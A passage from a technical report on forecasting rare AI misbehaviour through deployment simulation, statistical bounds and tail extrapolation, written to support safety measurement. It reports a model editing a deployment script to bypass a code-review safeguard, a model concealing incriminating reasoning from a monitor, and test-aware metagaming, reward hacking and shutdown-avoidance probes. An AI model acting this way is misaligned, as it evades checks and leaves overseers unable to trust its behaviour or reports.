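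An error of that size could reverse a decision. In the invented developer's hazard list, the agent may pay a fraudster in at most 10 of every 100,000 exposed sessions. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would put the agent well within that limit even if its true rate were 35.2, more than three times the limit.

### How blind the forecasts were

The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, so they were outcome-blinded. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The published forecasts are the April ones. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

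Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the comparison figures. A programming error had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates, and someone had entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made simulation look better. With the corrections, simulation still beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this as confirmation because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts had no statistically significant advantage over either method (p = 0.13 against the prompts and 0.64 against the old rates).

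This makes the study better evidence for how well an improved simulation can work than for how well OpenAI could forecast a model's behaviour just before its release. It does not suggest that the April forecasts were tuned to fit the answer.

### Why forecasts go wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own real conversations with the same model. Because the requests were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the environment. They also compared those replays with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2, which isolated the effect of the change in use.

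The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. This is fairly encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do.

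Changes in use still matter. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The variation suggests testers should replay the most recent conversations available. All the releases in the study belonged to one series, though, so the results do not show how well simulation would work after a large jump in capability.

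### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model only has to write text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other computers, and each result affects what it does next. Testers can rarely rebuild all those systems as they were during the original task. They also can't run an unreleased model on the live systems, because it might leak data or delete something.

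Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. To make them realistic, the team gave this simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
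- read-only access to network services

The team tested the simulator on a sample of about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had refined the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, improving the judge as well, so a different judge might still detect differences between simulated and real runs.

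In the same setting, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulation as in real use. Forecasting a new model's behavior is harder because it may take different steps from the old model, in which case the original conversation helps the simulator less.

OpenAI has since used the method on its newest models, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks through GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's cases, a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception for unreviewed code, then tried to deploy that code. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. OpenAI calls this very low, but it is high enough to measure in ordinary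 work.

The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

### Evaluation awareness

OpenAI says that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues tested in several ways whether GPT-5.2 could tell evaluations from real use. They first gave a separate copy of the model full transcripts and asked which of the two each came from. The copy classed 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with 98.9–100% of traditional tests. Obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for evaluations came mostly from people who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

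A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The team therefore had other models read GPT-5.2's written reasoning and look for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. These models rated, from 0 to 100, how much the metagaming seemed to affect GPT-5.2's decisions.

| Source of the transcripts | Classed as an evaluation | Contained metagaming | Average effect on decisions (0–100) |
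|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% | 0.05 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29% | 9.5 |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 62% | 50.5 |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 76% | 72.7 |

The copy recognised nearly all the mathematics problems as a test, but GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about the grader while solving them, and this had almost no effect on its decisions. In the tests for scheming and reward hacking, both figures were high. A developer who used those two kinds of test to predict ordinary behaviour would have reason to distrust the results, good or bad.

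These effect ratings are interpretations of what a model wrote, so they don't prove that awareness caused the behaviour. An experiment that changed only the clues that the model was being tested, and compared what it did, would give stronger evidence. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it.

GPT-5.2's figures for simulated traffic are encouraging, but they come from the easiest case, in which the model continued its own past chats. Astra continued coding tasks that several models had begun, and its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% a better guide to realism because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol over all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model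 had mentioned being tested, so stated awareness does not seem to explain the improvement.

Models may become more aware that they are being tested as developers train them further. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model from the same training run. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra expressed awareness in 50.6% of its test samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

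### The rarest behaviour that simulation can measure

A behaviour at OpenAI's floor of about one in 200,000 messages would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and often not at all. Williams and colleagues add half an event to every count to avoid a forecast of zero. Any model that never shows the behaviour in 200,000 replies therefore gets the same forecast of 0.25 per 100,000, which depends only on the sample size.

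Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than measuring a known one. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 traffic, the team predicted that it would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a threshold rate of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000 replies. To set this threshold, they assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds to find and that their audit would catch any that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each. In 700,000 replies, a behaviour at the threshold would appear 20 times on average and would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

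The audit found nothing new, as the team had predicted. But the threshold would be higher if the audit could miss a behaviour that appeared 10 times. The only evidence from these releases that the audit can find new misbehaviour is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking.

The invented developer can now see which limits in its hazard list it can measure. The limit for the bank entry is one failure in 10 million exposed sessions, which is far below the floor. The limit for the weapon entry is one in 1,000, but only 4 million of the billion sessions are exposed, so the limit over all sessions is one in 250,000. If the model were exactly at that limit, a random sample of 700,000 sessions would contain about three failures, too few for a reliable estimate. The limit for the payments entry is one in 10,000. That rate would be easy to measure, but the payments tool is new and doesn't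 appear in past conversations.

Testers could measure rarer failures by sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest. This would not help with dangers that come only with new abilities.

### When grading errors outnumber failures

A larger sample does not help much if the grader makes mistakes more often than the model fails. The rate at which a grader flags replies is

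flagged rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. If the model fails 100 times in 100,000 replies, the grader will flag about 90 failures and 10 harmless replies, so the total happens to be right. If the model fails only once in 100,000 replies, the grader will flag about 10.9 replies, almost eleven times the true number of failures. If the model fails at the bank entry's limit of one in 10 million replies, a grader checking 10 million replies would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and perhaps one real failure.

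False alarms can also make a forecast look better than it is. If the true rate doubled from one to two in 100,000 between the simulation and the release, the flagged rate would rise only from 10.9 to 11.8 in 100,000, and the forecast would seem nearly perfect. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but cannot reveal an error that affects both measurements. However, OpenAI had already validated those graders for its system cards, the safety documents published with its models.

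Reviewers can remove false alarms by reading every flagged reply, which is practical when there are a thousand. OpenAI's monitor for Codex has a top severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and in real traffic every flag at that level has so far been a false alarm. Finding the failures that a grader missed is much harder, because reviewers would have to read a vast number of unflagged replies to find one.

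Some graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If later models reveal less in their reasoning, the grader will flag fewer cases even if the models are just as dishonest. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and the monitor in the Codex comparison judged misalignment by reading that reasoning. Some of the 53% drop in serious flags could therefore come from better concealment or shorter reasoning rather than better behaviour.

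### What outsiders can measure with public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of about 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously.

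The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× using OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, the team also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are respectable for conversations that were two or three years old. They are accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, but not to check whether a model stays within a tight limit.

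Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When the team hid it from the graders, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect probably varies by category. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis of five OpenAI models, found that hiding the reasoning made errors roughly three times larger for concealed uncertainty, where a grader most needs to know what the model believed.

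A public collection of chats also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to bring out severe misbehaviour. The 11 models that appeared in both were in almost the same order. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about severe risks. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. They do not know which is right. They add that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order.

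WildChat is much less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll considered six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, and errors in these were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

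## What a test with no failures proves

Deployment simulation rarely catches a failure that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so a tester looking for one will usually count zero. A count of zero makes high failure rates implausible, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The larger the test, the lower the rates it makes implausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each session and testers run n independent sessions. The chance that every session is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper bound:

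(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is exact. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent sessions produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean sessions, the approximation gives 3% and the exact bound is 2.95%, and the two get closer as the test grows. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

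One million clean sessions therefore support only the claim that the model fails less than about 3 times in a million. At that rate, the running example's billion sessions a year could still include about 3,000 failures. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, the limit for the bank entry, testers need about 30 million clean sessions in which the agent has write access to a live system. Users start 40 million such sessions a year, so the test would need as many sessions as users start in nine months.

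95% confidence means that a model whose true failure rate is at or above the bound would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what the developer knew before the test.

A model that only just meets its limit will probably not pass. If the true failure rate is half the limit, a test of 30 million sessions has a 22% chance of finding no failures. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Testers could plan to allow one failure, but they would then need about 47 million sessions to support the same claim.

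### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes that the test is a random sample of future use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to calculate reliability in another. Even a small omission from the test can hide a failure rate higher than the bound. If a test leaves out situations that make up one session in 100,000, and the model always fails in them, its failure rate is at least 10 in a million. A clean test of any size would be no evidence against this. The assumption also fails if the model behaves well because it recognises the test, even if the prompts are a perfect sample.

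The formula also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles, to 6 in a million for a million sessions with no flagged failures. Testers can plant known failures among the transcripts and count how many the grader flags, but this measures the grader only on the kinds of failure they thought to plant.

Finally, the model in use must be the model that passed. If developers retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions or give it new tools, then strictly speaking the count of failure-free tests restarts at zero. Choosing among versions also weakens the result. If a developer tests ten versions whose true failure rates are all exactly at the bound, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and the developer will release that one.

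### A million variants of a thousand prompts

Independence is the easiest assumption to break, because a language model can turn 1,000 prompts into a million by rewording them. How much the extra prompts add depends on why the model fails. Suppose a small share of situations is dangerous, and the model fails in some fraction of the sessions in those situations. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate for each of two tests that ran a million sessions without a failure. It treats all rewordings of a prompt as the same situation.

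| How often the model fails in a dangerous situation | Bound from 1 million separate situations | Bound from 1,000 variants of each of 1,000 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 3 in a million | 3,000 in a million |
| 1 time in 100 | 3 in a million | 30 in a million |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 3 in a million | 4.7 in a million |

If the model fails every time, one variant per situation is enough, and the other 999,000 sessions add nothing. If it fails only once in 1,000 tries, repeating a situation is nearly as useful as testing a new one. For failures like those of Mythos 5, which were common once Anthropic rebuilt the right scenario, a tester should count situations, not sessions. A tester can't tell from a clean test which row applies, because there are no failures to study.

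Some benchmarks already account for related test cases. *AgentS4D* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents that work with files and tools, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates its 95% intervals by repeatedly drawing 76 whole tasks at random, keeping each task's variants together. This method only works if there are some failures. If no case had failed, every redraw would also have shown no failures, and the interval would have misleadingly shrunk to zero. In that case, the rule of three applied to 76 tasks would give an upper bound of about 4%.

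### Why engineers could not test their way to ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to take over critical controls. Littlewood and Strigini considered the requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who brings no other information, and found that a program which has run cleanly for t hours has this chance of running cleanly for s more:

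t / (t + s)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds of another billion. By the same formula, a model that has completed a million sessions without failure has only a 0.1% chance of completing the next billion without one. That figure is too pessimistic for most real products because the formula treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand, an assumption Littlewood and Strigini themselves call rather unrealistic.

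Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure less than quadrupled when the amount of testing grew nearly twelvefold. Common faults show up early and engineers remove them. The remaining faults each take a long time to find and contribute little to the total failure rate.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated test times for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. With one copy running, testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. But if the system receives an input only once a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 16 days.

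Language models partly benefit from this exception, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies whenever it likes. If a session takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies could complete the 30 million sessions for the bank entry in about three weeks. That is about 23 times the number of conversations in OpenAI's study, and it would be expensive but possible. With no safeguards, however, the invented developer would need 300 billion clean sessions to show that it meets its overall limit, which would take the same 10,000 copies about 570 years.

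Driving illustrates which harms testing can and can't measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers in the United States. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
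|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row is the rule of three. The last row requires far more testing because the cars will have some failures, and testers need many of them to tell a good record from a slightly better one. A developer that wants to claim its new model is 20% safer than the old one has the same problem.

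Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants therefore needed separate safety mechanisms as well. The aviation target of one in a billion excluded software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard.

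### What prior evidence adds

The rule of three leaves out everything the developer knew before the test, which Bayesian statistics can take into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities according to how likely the test result would be at each rate. If earlier models were safe and the new one differs little from them, a clean test can support an upper limit on the failure rate that is lower than 3/n.

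Suppose two assessors each want to know whether the bank agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, and both have seen a million clean sessions. Before the test, the first assessor considered all failure rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. After it, this assessor is 9.5% confident that the agent meets the limit, and would need 30 million clean sessions in total to reach 95%, the same number the rule of three gives.

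The second assessor has studied earlier models and starts with a 90% belief that the rate is 1 in 100 million and a 10% belief that something has gone wrong and the rate is 1 in a million. A million clean sessions have a 99% chance under the good rate and a 37% chance under the bad one:

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96

This assessor can claim 96% confidence, but started with 90% before the first session. The calculation also depends on the guess that a bad model would fail once in a million sessions, which would make a bad model fairly easy to detect. Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence on the prior. In one of their examples, an observer had to start with a 46% belief that a program would last a million hours to reach 50% after 1,000 hours without a failure.

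Such a strong prior needs evidence of its own. By their formula, if an observer starts with no opinion and a development method then succeeds n times out of n, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The second assessor's 90% would therefore require eight earlier models in a row that met the target of 1 in 100 million. Using the rule of three to show that just one of them met it would take 300 million sessions without a failure, or seven and a half years of the bank agent's use. The new model would also have to be similar enough to the old ones for their record to count.

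### Assuming the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior evidence without assuming more than it supports. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million". They then consider every prior that fits this statement and report the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what that worst case looks like. After a clean test, it places the trusted share of belief exactly at the target rate and the rest just above the limit, where a bad model is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. With prior confidence θ in a target ε, and a limit b, the result is

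confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This gives the second assessor 90.8% confidence after a million clean sessions instead of 96%, so the test added less than one percentage point. Reaching 95% takes 8.3 million clean sessions, still far fewer than 30 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident beforehand would need 57 million.

The driving figures show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles without a death would show that self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer would need 69 million miles, and one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two. After a failure, though, a conservative prior can require more testing than one that treats all rates as equally likely. For a stricter limit,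 and with one death during the test, even the 90% prior required 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for the prior that treats all rates as equally likely. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the original target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one.

The method also lets testers reuse evidence after a model changes, which is often more realistic than resetting the count to zero. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million clean miles and engineers then update it. If they are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no new miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test. Old evidence also helps only up to a point. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 clean scenarios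 in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to 90%, and adding more would hardly help.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) also let the assessor doubt this assumption, by assigning some probability to the possibility that one result makes the same result more likely next time. In the extreme case, every session has the same result as the first, so a million sessions without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

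Given this doubt, conservative confidence first rises with clean tests and then falls, because a very long clean run increasingly suggests that the tests were too easy or the grader was missing failures, rather than that the system is good. Confidence doesn't fall if the software might be perfect, but it may still stop short of the target. An assessor with 70% prior belief in perfection and 5% belief in linked results could never exceed about 93%. Nobody can plausibly claim that a language model is perfect, so the decline applies to language models.

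A few isolated failures can help build confidence in a system, because they are evidence against the idea that every test result repeats the last. Salako and Zhao found that in some cases a system with some failures eventually justified more confidence than one with none, although each failure greatly increased the amount of testing required.

### Extending the claim in stages

A developer does not have to prove a whole year's safety at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for aircraft. Flight tests and prior assurance would have to support only the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those months would then serve as evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since combined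 such staged releases with conservative Bayesian bounds for self-driving cars.

Without a strong prior, the stages must be short. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after a million sessions without a failure, there is a 95% chance that the next 50,000 will also have none. If they have none, the developer can allow slightly more sessions in the next stage. But the chance of reaching a billion sessions without a failure is still 0.1%, however many stages the developer uses. Stopping after the first failure prevents later ones, which helps much more when a failure is a bad payment than when it is a catastrophe.

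## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

The rule of three implies that testers need ten times as many sessions without a failure to show a failure rate ten times lower. They can sometimes avoid this by learning more from each run. They can measure how close each query comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the nearest misses. They can also run more of the cases where failures are likely and adjust the estimate for the oversampling, or break one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Each approach replaces part of the sampling with an assumption, and researchers have so far tested most of them only on small models or mild failures.

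### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability, p, of every query in a small evaluation set. They use the highest values to forecast the maximum p among many more queries from the same source.

They first convert each probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

As p approaches 1, −log p shrinks towards 0 and the score rises without limit. A straight line through the scores can therefore be extended indefinitely without giving a probability above 1.

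Next, they take the ten highest scores and work out what share of the queries scored at least as high as each. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for a share of about 1 in 1,000, the second highest for about 2 in 1,000, and so on. They then fit a straight line by least squares:

log(share) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n reaches, the share is 1/n, so

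−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in this last formula, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* has the correct sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives the forecast, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

For example, suppose the top 1-in-100 query has a p of 1 in a million and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p keeps falling by a third each time the queries become ten times rarer.

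| Query | −log p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

With the misprinted sign, the same line would put the top 1-in-100 query at 98.6%, although its measured value is 1 in a million.

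Small measurement errors have a larger effect the further the line is extended. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had a p of 1 in 100,000 instead, the forecast for the top 1-in-a-million query would drop from 6.5% to about 0.13%. Fitting ten points makes the line steadier, but all ten come from the extreme end of one random sample.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel pattern, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a similarly regular way as developers use more computing power.

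### Three ways to express the risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is about 6.5% for a million queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it is about one query in 2.6 million.
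- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If the same line holds for all queries, it is about 74% for a million queries.

Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find the best prompt and repeat it. For accidents in ordinary use, aggregate risk is more relevant, and it can be high even when the worst query usually gets a safe answer. The average failure rate over all queries in the example is about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of that comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a 1,000-query test would miss most of those queries.

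### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each chemical or topic, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024.

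The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error almost fivefold.

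Forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were off by a factor of about six on average, compared with several thousand for the bell curve. The method was also modestly useful for planning attacks. When the team used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write red-teaming queries on a fixed budget, it chose the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference.

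Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword within it. This takes little compute, because testers can calculate the probability from a single run of the model. But a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. The team therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. However, this test had too few answers per query to measure probabilities far below 1%, so the behaviour it covered was much more common than in the other experiments.

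The method also worked well when the team varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own files elsewhere. On questions where no instructions in the evaluation set made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the average error was again a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues warn that these answers may not reflect what the model does with more open-ended prompts.

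All these forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation set. The hypothetical developer would have to extend the line by a factor of a million, from 1,000 sessions to a billion. The experiments also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when usage changes. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that a developer can update the line and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

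### Why forecasts err high, and when they err low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows that the method usually overestimates risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* traces this to where the method plots the points. It plots the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but on average (on a log scale) that score is closer to a 1-in-1,780 event. It plots the tenth-highest score at about 1 in 100, which is much nearer the correct value of about 1 in 105. The top score therefore looks less rare than it is, so the fitted line rises too quickly. Testers can remove this bias by plotting the points differently, but the random error remains.

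Other errors depend on the model. A straight line underestimates the worst scores if the model's scores rise faster and faster among rarer queries, and overestimates them if the scores level off.

The most dangerous error occurs when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of query that causes many failures. Suppose one query in 100,000 describes a live database as a test copy, and the model fails on half of these. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none. Even a line that fits the other queries well then describes only those queries. This may help explain why the forecasts for toxic WildChat prompts were too low. A better forecasting formula would not help if the scores on common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

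*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* therefore proposes changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, the researchers repeatedly split the training queries into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first to the second. They allowed only changes that would lower a query's risk score, so that the model would not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Ordinary safety training cut it less than sixfold, perhaps because lowering every score equally leaves the shape of the tail unchanged.

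On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut the squared error by a factor of 3.3. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the training would work on a frontier model.

### Sampling risky groups more heavily

Testers who know roughly where failures happen can use stratified sampling. They divide sessions into groups, measure the failure rate in each group separately, and weight each result by the group's share of real use:

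failure rate = Σ share of group × failure rate in group

The bank entry allows one failure in 10 million exposed sessions. Suppose that in 1% of exposed sessions a user asks the agent to move or delete data. If all the failures happen in that group, the agent can fail there once in 100,000 sessions and still meet the limit. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 sessions from that group without a failure, instead of 30 million from all exposed sessions.

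The saving depends on knowing that the other 99% of sessions are safe. If testers have no evidence for this, they still need about 30 million clean sessions from the larger group. Stratified sampling therefore works best when something outside the test rules out failures in a group, such as a permission setting that makes deletion impossible.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also lets testers change the model that answers. They sample from a less safe model that fails often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it.

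For a fixed query, let t(y) be the probability that the target model, meaning the one under test, gives answer y. Let u(y) be the probability that the unsafe model gives it, and let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is a sum over all possible answers:

p = Σ t(y) × h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by u(y) leaves the total unchanged:

p = Σ u(y) × [t(y) / u(y)] × h(y)

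This is now an average over answers from the unsafe model. Testers can therefore draw k answers from it and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [t(yᵢ) / u(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

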